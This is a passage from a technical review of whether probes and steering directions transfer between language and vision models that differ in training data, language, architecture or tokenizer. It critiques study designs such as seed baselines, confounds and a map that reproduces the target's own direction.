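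They then asked whether the second language had moved English concepts. For each model pair, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other concepts and 50 contrasts, such as white and red. A contrast defines a direction û of length 1 from one word's activation to the other's. A concept such as "wedding dress", with activation x, has position x·û along that direction. The score is the absolute difference between a concept's positions in the two models, averaged over the concepts. They subtracted the average score between English-only models with different seeds, so zero means that the second language changed the positions no more than a new seed does.

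Four comparisons separate the effect of the second language from the effects of other differences. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the English-only model and the second is for the bilingual one. A run of 1,500 steps covers about 50 million tokens. The last column divides the median excess by the seed baseline, which is 2.26 after 1,500 steps and 3.20 after 3,000.

| English steps | Total steps | English documents | Median excess over seed baseline | Excess as a share of the baseline |
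|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 3,000 | Shared | 0.16 | 7% |
| 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 and 3,000 | Separate | 0.18 | 8% |
| 3,000 and 1,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 | Shared | 0.53 | 17% |
| 3,000 and 1,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 | Separate | 0.32 | 10% |

In the first two rows, both models train on the same amount of English, but the bilingual one trains for twice as long. In the last two, both train for the same length of time, but the bilingual one trains on half as much English. Of these three differences, only the second language is present in all four rows.

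Swapping the English documents had no consistent effect. It raised the median slightly in one case and lowered it in the other, and results for individual languages also moved in both directions. If concepts depended on particular pages, separate documents should have increased the difference. Adding a language produced a positive median in every comparison. This is what one would expect if a new distribution matters and new documents hardly do. Comparing two English-only models trained on separate documents would test the effect of documents more directly, but none of the four comparisons does this.

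### How large the shift is

Changing only the seed moves concepts much further than adding a second language does. The difference between an English-only and a bilingual model is 7 to 17% larger than the difference between two English-only models with different seeds. Comparing nearest neighbours gives a similar result. On a scale where 1 means that two models share none of a concept's 25 nearest neighbours, two English-only models with different seeds score 0.77, and an English-only and a bilingual model score 0.79.

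Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual model with only one seed, which they list as a limitation. The differences between, for example, French and Dutch could therefore be due to random variation in training. The same is true of their examples of single concepts that move towards opposite ends of a contrast in different bilingual models.

The baseline is also uncertain. It comes from three pairs of English models, and its standard deviation at 1,500 steps is 0.18, about as large as the effect in the first two rows. Every language's result subtracts this same baseline, so if it is too low, all eight results are too high. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent results would be. More seeds would show how much of the excess is real.

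The shift extends beyond cultural concepts. Most of the 1,000 concepts concern topics such as food, religion and law, but 100 ordinary physical words, including body parts, shifted slightly more (0.48 compared with 0.39, averaged over the comparisons with shared documents). The shift was largest in the middle layers, which researchers often use to extract concept directions.

The rotation matters less in this experiment than the description suggests. A rotation Q preserves every product of two vectors, so if it acts on both the concept and the contrast,

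(Qx)·(Qû) = x·û.

The concept's position is the same with or without the map. Consistent with this, the average excess was exactly 0.386 whether Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the rotation on the input word vectors or on the later activations. The experiment therefore measures whether two models arrange concepts alike, but it doesn't test a direction from one model in the other.

An unrestricted linear map can change angles, so it might have removed some of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues report a larger excess, 0.58, with such a map, but they fitted it on the input word vectors and then applied it to later layers. How well a probe would translate between these models remains unknown.

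### Broad content and fine relations

The two studies can both be right because they measure agreement at different scales. Finding a sentence's translation among 1,000 candidates only requires the converted activation to be closer to the right sentence than to 999 others, which are mostly about other things. A small shift of "wedding dress" between white and red would rarely change the result. Moving "France" into a German model is a similarly coarse test. Comparing where two models place one concept along one contrast is a much finer test.

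Zhou and colleagues' results point the same way. Whole sentences matched better than words, and most of the rotation's error lay outside the directions in which the target's activations vary most. So broad content seems to survive even a complete change of language, while finer relations shift.

Changing only the seed causes most of that shift, so the data can explain only the smaller part. Some of the shift may also reflect short training. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models on at most 100 million tokens, and the positions of less common concepts could stabilize with more text.

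This suggests that a probe for a broad concept is more likely to keep working after a change of training text than the exact angle between two related concepts is to stay the same. The evidence for probes is indirect, because in these language experiments only Conneau and colleagues trained something on labels in one model and used it in another, and they transferred several layers rather than a single direction.

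*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) changes the training images but keeps the task the same. It compares an object detector trained on street photographs with the same detector trained on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In the final part of the network, which locates and labels objects, CKA between the two detectors averaged 0.30 to 0.34. Two detectors both trained on the game images scored 0.61 to 0.65 there. The first 13 layers scored above 0.9 even between detectors trained on different images, but all the detectors took those layers from one network trained on ImageNet, so the high scores are only weak evidence about what networks learn independently. The comparison also used only 200 test images, all of them photographs, at a much lower resolution than in training.

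### What the corpora still share

Two corpora in different languages still describe the same world. Paris is the capital of France in both, and rain makes things wet. The corpora also come from people with similar bodies and interests, which may be a separate reason why their descriptions of the world are similar.

Some of the overlap may be more direct, because documents in two of the corpora could be translations of each other. Chang and colleagues drew partly on text gathered for NLLB, a machine translation project, and removed languages for which they had only Bible text, which suggests that the corpora they kept contain some Bible text too. The check for stray English would not have found these translations, because each is in the right language. Retraining without the translated documents would show whether they affect the results.

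*Social-JEPA* (2026) reduces the overlap in another way. It trains encoders separately on different views of one simulated or recorded environment, without shared weights or any objective that links them, and a linear map can still connect them afterwards. The encoders learn without human descriptions of the environment, so their agreement is harder to attribute to habits of language. But the views still overlap in content, because they show the same underlying states by design.

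*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open question for models trained on large web collections. The natural abstraction hypothesis assumes a shared world, so overlap that comes from the world is not a flaw. The Goldfish results support the hypothesis better than agreement between two models trained on the same text could.

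### Putting an architecture result in proportion

These experiments test whether concepts are robust to a change of training data. They don't directly test a change of substrate, because every main comparison is between models of the same architecture.

These experiments are still needed to judge the size of an architecture effect, but that requires measurements in the same units, which we don't yet have. Wang and colleagues measured correlations between features, Zhou and colleagues measured CKA and retrieval, and Mukherjee and colleagues measured positions along contrasts.

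Researchers could compare the effect of the architecture directly with that of the second language by training a Mamba model on Mukherjee and colleagues' English text, with the same tokenizer and for 1,500 steps, and scoring it on the same 50 contrasts. They would first have to put every model's activations on the same scale, because positions depend on the length of the activations.

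## Comparisons of released models that differ in everything at once

Most published tests of translatability compare models that different companies built, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Anyone can download these models and many people use them, so a tool that worked across them would be useful. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) started from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose features already had written descriptions. Training an autoencoder and describing its features is expensive, and researchers normally repeat the work for every new model. Puri and colleagues instead ran Gemma and a second model on the same 500,000 passages and fitted a rotation between Gemma's features and the second model's activations. They then used a Gemma feature for chess terms to find, without any labelled examples of chess, a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that responds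 to commentary on chess games.

These models make it harder to tell why a concept translates, because they differ in so many ways. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, Gemma has 48 layers, while Llama and Qwen have 32. Each model has its own tokenizer and training text, and each company used its own method to tune its model to follow instructions. The typical length of an activation also differs. At the layer Sadeghi and Becker used, it is about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma.

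### Detecting and changing a concept in three companies' models

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness as well as sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe had to rank true answers to a question above false ones, and steering had to widen the margin by which the model preferred the true answer. The table gives each imported direction's performance as a share of the target's own. The maps were fitted on neutral text, and each role followed its own rule.

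| Source and target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker decided before running the experiment to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Two cases show strong sharing for both probing and steering (sentiment into Qwen, from either of the other models), and one shows it for probing only (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma). The other nine are inconclusive because steering kept between 50 and 80%.

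Comparing the two percentages directly exaggerates the evidence that models agree more on how to detect a concept than on how to change it, because they measure different things and the one for probes makes the loss look smaller. A ranking can't be more than 100% correct, and the targets' own probes already rank 96 to 98% of pairs correctly. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, 97% correct means that the two averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A probe that loses a third of that separation still ranks almost 90% of pairs correctly, which is about 84% of the above-chance performance. Measured by separation, the imported probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in 9 cases instead of 11.

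The maps may also cause part of the steering loss. They explained 48 to 70% of the variance in new neutral text, but only 13 to 47% in the reviews and the answers to questions. The 12 cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent. Gemma appears in eight of them, so anything peculiar to Gemma affects all eight.

The sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen, once converted, pointed nowhere near Gemma's own mean difference, with cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02. They still steered Gemma at about 70% of the strength of its own direction, so comparing only the angles would have made the conversion look like a failure. Sadeghi and Becker's explanation is that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

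### A map that already contains the answer

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report stronger results in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They moved steering directions for eleven concepts, several related to safety, between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The imported directions worked about as well as the target model's own, and often slightly better.

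In the main experiment, however, they fitted each map on the same texts that define the concept, using least squares without a penalty. For seven of the concepts, the steering direction is the average difference between k pairs of texts, one with the concept (h⁺) and one without it (h⁻). If the number of texts is no larger than the number of values in A's activation, least squares can normally fit all of them perfectly, so that M h_A = h_B for every text (ignoring the offset, which cancels). Then

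Mδ_A = (1/k) Σ M(h_A⁺ − h_A⁻) = (1/k) Σ (h_B⁺ − h_B⁻) = δ_B.

The imported direction is then B's own direction whatever A has learned, even if A's activations are random noise. Activations have 3,584 numbers in Qwen2 7B and 4,096 in the two Llama models, so any concept with fewer than about 1,800 pairs of texts would have this problem.

The results look as one would expect if it did. For corrigibility, Llama 2 gave the matching answer a probability of 63.8% without steering, 91.2% with its own direction, and 91.4% with the direction from either of the other models. As a control, Huang and colleagues replaced the map with a random matrix, and steering failed. That control can't detect the problem, because a random matrix isn't fitted to B's activations.

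They also ran a fairer test, in which they fitted the map on texts for a different concept. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each output expressed the emotion. The table shows how much the change of texts matters for happiness and fear, giving the increase in rating from the imported direction as a share of the increase from the target model's own direction.

| Source and target | Happiness, map fitted on happiness texts | Happiness, map fitted on another concept | Fear, map fitted on fear texts | Fear, map fitted on another concept |
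|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 109% | 2% | 131% | 9% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 119% | 36% | 83% | 50% |
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 122% | 26% | 204% | −8% |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 68% | 68% | 81% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 114% | 5% | 146% | −11% |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 119% | 112% | 196% | 5% |

With the fairer maps, the average falls to about 42% for happiness and 9% for fear. Individual results are noisy because the researchers chose the steering strengths by hand. But for fear, only one of six cases keeps more than a tenth of the effect, and it is between two models from the same company. Huang and colleagues call the generalisation strong because most of these results still beat the unsteered model, which is a weak test.

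Their other concepts translated better. On multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, a map fitted on one behaviour usually worked for another. But the texts for all seven have the same form, a prompt followed by one of two answers, so each map was tested on texts of the same form as those it was fitted on.

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering directions for two safety tasks in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, often using a smaller model to adjust a larger one. They also mapped between base models and fine-tuned versions of the same models, so the two models in each of these pairs are not independent.

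### A failure with several explanations

Cárdenas Piepereit compared four models from four companies. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. The fourth was the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions. He trained a small neural network, rather than a linear map, to convert one model's activations for a question into another's. He then tested it on 20 questions not used in training, checking whether each converted activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same question than to its activations for the other 19.

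Between the decoders, the network found the right question for 9 or 10 of the 20. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it found the right question for 1 of the 20, the number expected from guessing.

He then tested whether the target could use the converted activation. He gave the target the bare prompt "Answer:", replaced its activation at the end of the prompt with the converted one, and had it generate 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. Seven of 30 trials succeeded from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and none did when he inserted the activation for a wrong question. No trial succeeded from either of the other decoders into Mistral.

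The positive result is fragile. The 30 trials are ten questions with three random seeds each, so the seven successes could come from as few as three questions. The significance test treats the trials as independent, and even so the corrected p-value was 0.047. The content that carried over also matched the original question only loosely. After receiving the activation for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have.

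The failed transfers don't establish Cárdenas Piepereit's conclusion that transfer depends on the architecture. Transfer worked into Phi-3 but not into Mistral, and both are decoders, so being a decoder can't explain the difference. He lists other possible causes: Mistral is larger, this version of it had no instruction tuning, its best layer for transfer may be a different one, and he compressed its weights to save memory. Compression is a less likely cause because he compressed Phi-3's weights in the same way, but the experiment doesn't separate the other three.

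FLAN-T5 raises the same difficulty. Unlike the decoders, it reads in both directions, but it also learned from different text, was trained to fill in missing passages, and had different instruction tuning. Cárdenas Piepereit chose the four models partly to tell the effect of architecture from the effect of training data, but FLAN-T5 is the only one that reads in both directions, so the effect of that difference can't be separated from the effects of its training. The similarity scores don't separate them either. In the middle layers, CKA was higher among the decoders (0.16 to 0.42) than between a decoder and FLAN-T5 (at most 0.11), but the ranges for neighbour overlap were nearly the same (0.19 to 0.43 and 0.10 to 0.40).

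### How much text the models share

Successes have a confound of their own, which is that the models may have read much the same text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* compares 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families, along with 25 vision models. After a rotation, it takes two inputs i and j and measures whether the step from one to the other points the same way in both models:

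cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j).

The average was 0.73 between language models and close to zero between untrained ones. The paper acknowledges that most of these language models were trained on overlapping collections, including GitHub, books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It calls two models independent if their developers designed, trained and selected data for them separately, even when the data came from the same sources. It doesn't measure how much training text the models share.

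Such a measurement would need careful interpretation. Suppose two companies start from the same archive and each keeps a fifth of the pages. If both choose at random, about a fifth of each company's pages will also be in the other's collection. If both use similar filters for well-written, informative pages, the two collections could be nearly identical. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which case is closer to the truth.

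A small overlap between training sets would not make the data independent either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on separate English documents from the same source had no consistent effect on how models arranged concepts. Two models trained on entirely different pages could still have learned from the same mixture of news, encyclopaedia articles and forum posts, and counting shared pages would not reveal this.

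Models also learn from text that other models wrote. One of the Llama models that Puri and colleagues examined had further training on the output of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. A Qwen model trained on R1's output would share that source of training text, although the names Llama and Qwen suggest unrelated families. Developers can also train on model output by accident, because web pages now contain a good deal of text from chatbots. To measure how much this happens, researchers would need to know which model wrote which passages in each training collection, and developers often don't know this themselves.

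Shared training text could have produced the agreement Sadeghi and Becker found on their third concept. They labelled each of 4,000 factual questions by whether a model answered it correctly in any of six attempts, then looked for a direction that represents "unknown". Probes imported from another model kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The models may represent their own ignorance in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect obscure subjects, which appeared rarely in all three models' training data because few web pages mention them.

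### How far word counts can go

Shared text affects models partly through simple statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, and researchers can test how much of a successful transfer those statistics explain. The most useful evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026), which studies 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. For each word at a given layer, Murphy and Brostow compute the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text, averaged over many contexts.

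Murphy and Brostow then formed 56 cross-family pairs from 17 of these models. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions of 300 others. Steering towards one word also changes the probabilities of many more. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared these side effects across about 2,500 words. In the middle layers, the side effects of a transferred direction had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the target model's own direction. The correlation was 0.85 with an unrestricted linear map and about zero with a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

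To compare tokenizers, the researchers used only words that are a single token in all five model families, which leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. These words are easier than average. Fehlauer and colleagues found that even runs with different seeds agree best on common words, so the result may not extend to rare ones.

To test the influence of word statistics, Murphy and Brostow used GloVe, an older method that computes a vector for each word from counts of the words near it. They removed the part of each model's arrangement of words that GloVe and similar counts could predict. In the later layers, CKA between families fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so most of the agreement doesn't come from these counts. It could still come from features of a shared corpus that GloVe ignores, such as word order, facts and the structure of longer passages.

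In another experiment, Murphy and Brostow took the difference between a language model's directions for two objects, such as an elephant and a dog, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. Adding the rotated difference to the representation of a photograph of a dog made Qwen3-VL identify the animal as an elephant. Across many pairs of objects, this worked 87% of the time, or 74% when they limited the rotation to 300 dimensions. GloVe vectors, which are built from counts of neighbouring words and also have 300 dimensions, worked 51% of the time, more than two thirds of the language model's success rate at equal dimension. A concept direction can evidently transfer because of regularities in text that can be found without a neural network.

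### What a success and a failure are worth

If a concept translates between two models that differ in architecture, size, tokenizer and training text, then those differences together did not destroy it. Two of them could in principle cancel out, but it is hard to see how. An experiment that changes only the architecture can show less, because it leaves open whether the concept would survive a change of text. Changing everything at once is therefore a good design for anyone who expects success, but it does little to explain a failure, which could be due to any of the differences or to the map between the models.

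An example with invented numbers illustrates how lopsided this is. Suppose a concept comes either from the world or from habits particular to certain texts. A concept from the world would translate between two very different models 50% of the time, with mismatched tokenizers and poor maps causing the failures. A concept from habits of text would translate 5% of the time between models trained on separate data, and 45% of the time between models trained on similar web pages.

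| | Effect of a success on the odds that the concept comes from the world | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | multiplied by 10 (0.50/0.05) | multiplied by 0.53 (0.50/0.95) |
| Similar data | multiplied by 1.1 (0.50/0.45) | multiplied by 0.91 (0.50/0.55) |

With separate data, one success is worth far more than one failure. With similar data, neither says much about where the concept comes from.

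The transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma are probably closer to the second row. They still provide some evidence about substrate. Sentiment probes kept working between models with different initial weights, sizes and numbers of layers, so none of these can matter very much for sentiment when the training text is similar. But a well-controlled experiment on one corpus would support the same conclusion and would also have a seed baseline.

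### Models that learned from pictures and models that learned from text

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* answers the objection about shared text mainly with pairs of a vision model and a language model, whose training data hardly overlap directly. With pictures and their captions as matching inputs, agreement averaged 0.31 for these pairs, compared with 0.73 for pairs of language models. If the agreement were spread evenly over all directions, a linear map would explain about 10% of the variance for the vision-language pairs and 53% for the language pairs (the squares of the two figures). Averaging over many examples of each concept raised the agreement to 0.49 and 0.91, respectively.

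Some of the vision models, such as CLIP, learned from captions, so shared text could account for their agreement with language models. DINO provides better evidence because it learns from pictures without captions or labels. Its agreement with Llama 3 8B was 0.306, almost the same as CLIP's 0.311. Captions in the training data therefore don't explain the agreement, although people still chose what to photograph and what to write about.

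The paper's other two replies are weaker. The first is that untrained models show almost no agreement, which rules out architecture as the explanation, but not shared data. The second is an agreement of 0.38 between a vision model trained on ImageNet and a version of CLIP trained on captioned web pictures. The two datasets are different, but both consist largely of photographs that people put online.

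The drop from 0.73 to 0.31 doesn't measure how much shared text contributes, because a vision model also has a different objective and a different kind of input, and either could lower the agreement.

Murphy and Brostow tested steering, not just similarity. They used 19 image classifiers trained only on ImageNet, which sort pictures into 1,000 numbered classes and receive no text. They fitted a rotation between each classifier and each of the 23 language models on nearly 600 class names, then tested it on 120 others. They excluded close relatives of the test classes from the fit. Adding a language model's direction for a word to a classifier multiplied the odds of the matching class by about 20, relative to the other classes. Directions from the classifiers also steered the language models, and steering worked both ways in all 437 pairings.

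The effect is real but partial. On a logarithmic scale, it was 23% as strong as the effect of the classifier's own direction, and 20% when the transfer ran the other way. About two thirds of the effect also raised the scores of closely related classes. The intended class gained more than all of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance, so mostly the broad category transfers.

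Except for the larger Gemma models, which were also trained on images, these language models shared no type of training data with the classifiers. That puts the result much closer to the first row of the table than any transfer between Llama and Qwen. The part that transferred is good evidence that something other than shared documents links the two kinds of model. The 77 to 80% that did not transfer is hard to interpret because the data, objective, input and size all differ.

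Human categories could still link the vision and language models. People chose the 1,000 classes from a dictionary of English nouns and labelled every picture, so the classifiers had to learn distinctions that English makes. DINO learns without labels and would avoid this, but the two studies' results for it differ. Murphy and Brostow added a classifier to trained DINO models and found that their word directions matched those of language models no better than when the DINO layers were randomised (neighbour overlaps of 0.140 and 0.174). They suggest that such directions line up only when a network has been trained end to end to produce meaningful outputs. When human labels and captions are excluded, there is evidence that vision and language models arrange the same scenes in partly similar ways, but none yet that a direction from one can steer the other.

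## Experiments that vary several factors separately

The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that were compared differed in nearly everything, so nobody can say which difference caused a loss in translation. Researchers who train their own models can change each factor alone, then change two together, and compare the results.

### An invented example with two factors

Suppose researchers train transformers and recurrent networks on two collections of text and transfer a probe between pairs of models. The translatability figures below are invented. Every pair also differs in random seed, so the baseline is 0.90, the figure for pairs that differ only in seed.

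| | Same training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| New architecture | 0.86 | 0.60 |

- **Substrate effect:** changing only the architecture costs 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04.
- **Data effect:** changing only the training data costs 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.
- **Interaction:** if the two losses simply added up, changing both would cost 0.24 and leave 0.66. It actually leaves 0.60, so a further 0.06 disappears only when both change.

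Someone who compares released models sees only the 0.60. With a seed baseline from elsewhere, they can calculate the total drop of 0.30. But an architecture effect of 0.20 and a data effect of 0.04 could give the same total, as could many other combinations.

Because of the interaction, changing the architecture causes a drop of 0.04 when the data stay the same and 0.10 when the data change too (0.70 − 0.60). This could happen if the second collection rarely mentioned the concept and recurrent networks needed more examples to learn it.

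A small interaction can also come from the choice of scale. If we convert each figure x to log(x/(1 − x)), a common choice for shares between 0 and 1, the separate effects predict 0.61 for changing both factors, and the interaction almost disappears. No conversion of this kind can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect.

Interactions are also hard to measure because the error in all four figures contributes to the result. If each figure has an independent standard error of 0.03, the interaction has a standard error of 0.06, which is as large as the interaction itself.

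### Number representations in four architectures

Among studies of language models, the one by Fu and colleagues comes closest to varying the factors separately. They trained models with about 300 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and varied the data, architecture, optimiser and tokenizer in turn.

The concept they studied was the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. (The remainder for 10 is the last digit.) Their tokenizer gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token, so each number has one vector in the table that converts tokens into activations. They trained linear probes to read the remainder from this vector and tested them on numbers left out of the probe's training. Their score, kappa, is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy:

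κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

where T is the number of possible remainders. For the last digit, a kappa of 85 means that the probe is right 86.5% of the time.

These are the results for the last digit. AdamW and Muon are optimisers, and Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent architectures.

| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 70 | 78 |
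| Mamba-2 | 80 | 77 |
| LSTM | about 0 | not reported |

The first three rows combine each architecture with each optimiser, and the ranking of the architectures depends on the optimiser. The transformer beats Mamba-2 by 9 points with Muon but loses to it by 8 with AdamW, so the two are almost equal on average. An experimenter who had used only one optimiser would have reported a clear winner. However, the three random seeds behind each figure seem to be for the probe rather than the language model, so retraining the language models might change differences of this size.

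### Why the LSTM failed

The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so its chance-level result should be compared with the transformer's AdamW score of 72, not the 85 used in headline comparisons. The gap is still very large. Some of it could be due to size, because the LSTM has 101 million weights outside the token table and the other models have 185 to 189 million. An LSTM with four layers instead of twelve did no better, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that capacity isn't the problem, but testing a smaller network can't show whether a larger one would succeed.

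Fu and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment in which they added residual connections to the twelve-layer LSTM. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can pass through the layer unchanged. With these connections, kappa rose from chance to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling odd from even. Residual connections normally add no weights, so capacity can't explain this improvement.

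Recurrence itself isn't the obstacle either, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. "Architecture" is therefore too coarse a label, since one small component can matter more than the choice between attention and recurrence. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that adding Canon layers, small components that mix information between neighbouring tokens, drastically changed how architectures compared on synthetic tasks.

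### A periodic pattern without a linear probe

The LSTM's number vectors have the repeating pattern with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the period-10 pattern is stronger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues proved that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

Their proof represents each number 10m + r, where r is its last digit, by the single value 5r + Bm.

- If B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40. A linear classifier can separate all ten digits.
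- If B = 60, the number 7 lies at 35, 17 at 95 and 27 at 155, with numbers ending in every other digit in between. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% of the numbers right.

In both cases, the average value for numbers ending in 7 is exactly 5 higher than for numbers ending in 6, so the component that repeats every ten numbers is equally strong. Only the spread among numbers with the same last digit has changed.

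The LSTM has a version of the same problem in many dimensions. Among numbers with the same last digit, the variance along the widest direction is about 8,600 times the variance along the narrowest. Residual connections reduced this ratio to about 1,000.

### The limit this sets on linear maps

A probe transferred from A to B scores B's activation by w·(R h_B + c), which is a linear function of h_B. The transferred probe is therefore a linear probe on B and can't be more accurate than B's best linear probe. If no linear probe can read the last digit from the LSTM's vectors for new numbers, a probe transferred from a transformer by a linear map can't either.

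Here, changing only the substrate, while keeping the same text, tokenizer and optimiser, removed a concept's linear form. But Wang and colleagues found that features matched almost as well between Pythia and Mamba as between two Pythia models. Whether a concept survives a change of architecture therefore depends on the concept and the architectures.

The LSTM still contains the information, because every number has its own vector. A lookup table could therefore convert each vector into the right last digit, and a nonlinear map might translate the concept. The probes were also applied only to the input table, whereas translation experiments usually use middle layers, where the LSTM might represent last digits differently.

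The linear probe that researchers manage to train can be worse than the best one possible. With 1,000 numbers and vectors of 1,024 dimensions, some linear probe can almost certainly label every number correctly by memorising them, but Fu and colleagues found that a probe trained on nine tenths of the numbers failed on the rest. A probe imported from a transformer could in principle do better, because it would bring in what the transformer had learned about all the numbers. Fu and colleagues fitted no maps between their models, so this is untested.

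Translatability also stops working as a measure in this case, because the LSTM's own probe is barely better than chance and the ratio's denominator is therefore close to zero. Experimenters need to report the target's own result as well as the ratio. That result can vary widely between released models. For the remainder after division by 3, Fu and colleagues measured a kappa of 99.8 in Llama 3 8B and 34 in Llama 3.2 1B. A probe from the 8B model could therefore work poorly in the 1B model even if the map between them were accurate.

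### Changing what the model can learn from

Fu and colleagues tested the role of data by making nine changes to training while keeping the transformer and the Muon optimiser the same. The periodic pattern remained after every change, but the probe for the last digit failed after at least one.

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77 |
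| At most 2 numbers | 53 |
| Only 1 number | 45 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The models learn about last digits from at least two sources, the surrounding words and the other numbers. When the numbers come from other documents, they keep their usual order but no longer relate to the surrounding words, and kappa falls by more than half. Kappa falls almost as far when the model can use only one number at a time, so that the numbers still relate to the words but it can't combine information from several numbers.

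Only the last two changes alter the text. The other seven restrict which earlier tokens the model can use. They could equally count as changes to the substrate, because a network that can look back only two tokens performs a different computation. The two replacements are therefore better evidence for separating the effects of substrate and data.

The loss also affects later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers.

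These experiments don't show whether data or architecture matters more, because the apparent size of each effect depends on how drastic a change the experimenters chose. Replacing the transformer with Gated DeltaNet lowers the score by about 8 points, and so does limiting the model to eight numbers at a time. Using an LSTM removes the concept's linear form, and so does random replacement. The experimenters also made the data changes only with the transformer, so we don't know how substrate and data interact, such as whether Mamba-2 would have lost more or less from the same changes.

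### The tokenizer and the seed

Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. Probes recovered the remainders almost perfectly when the tokenizer split the numbers, but performed near chance when each number was a single token. However, the single-token task was also much smaller, with only about 500,000 sums, and the models trained on each one about 1,000 times.

A follow-up experiment removed this confound. It used six-digit addition throughout and changed only whether the tokenizer split the numbers. Only the models with split numbers learned the remainders.

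The single-token sums also show why one training run per condition isn't enough. With AdamW, the model learned to add pairs it had not seen under one seed but never did under the other.

### Sorting existing models by their attributes

Training many models is expensive, so researchers often collect released ones instead. They label each model by its architecture, objective, data and size, then check which shared labels are associated with similar activations.

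*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) uses CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 sets of test pictures. It then tests whether pairs that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. The average correlation between sets was 0.76. The correlation varied most with the training objective, and architecture and size seemed to matter less.

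However, the models' training objectives overlap heavily with their training data. Every model trained on the largest collections learned from pictures with text, every model trained on ImageNet-21k learned from labels, and no picture-and-text model trained on either version of ImageNet. No statistical method can fully separate objective from data when some combinations don't exist. The researchers acknowledge this and ran a check with six models that combine three objectives with two architectures, but the training data still differed. One of the self-supervised models had trained on ImageNet-1k and the other on 142 million pictures.

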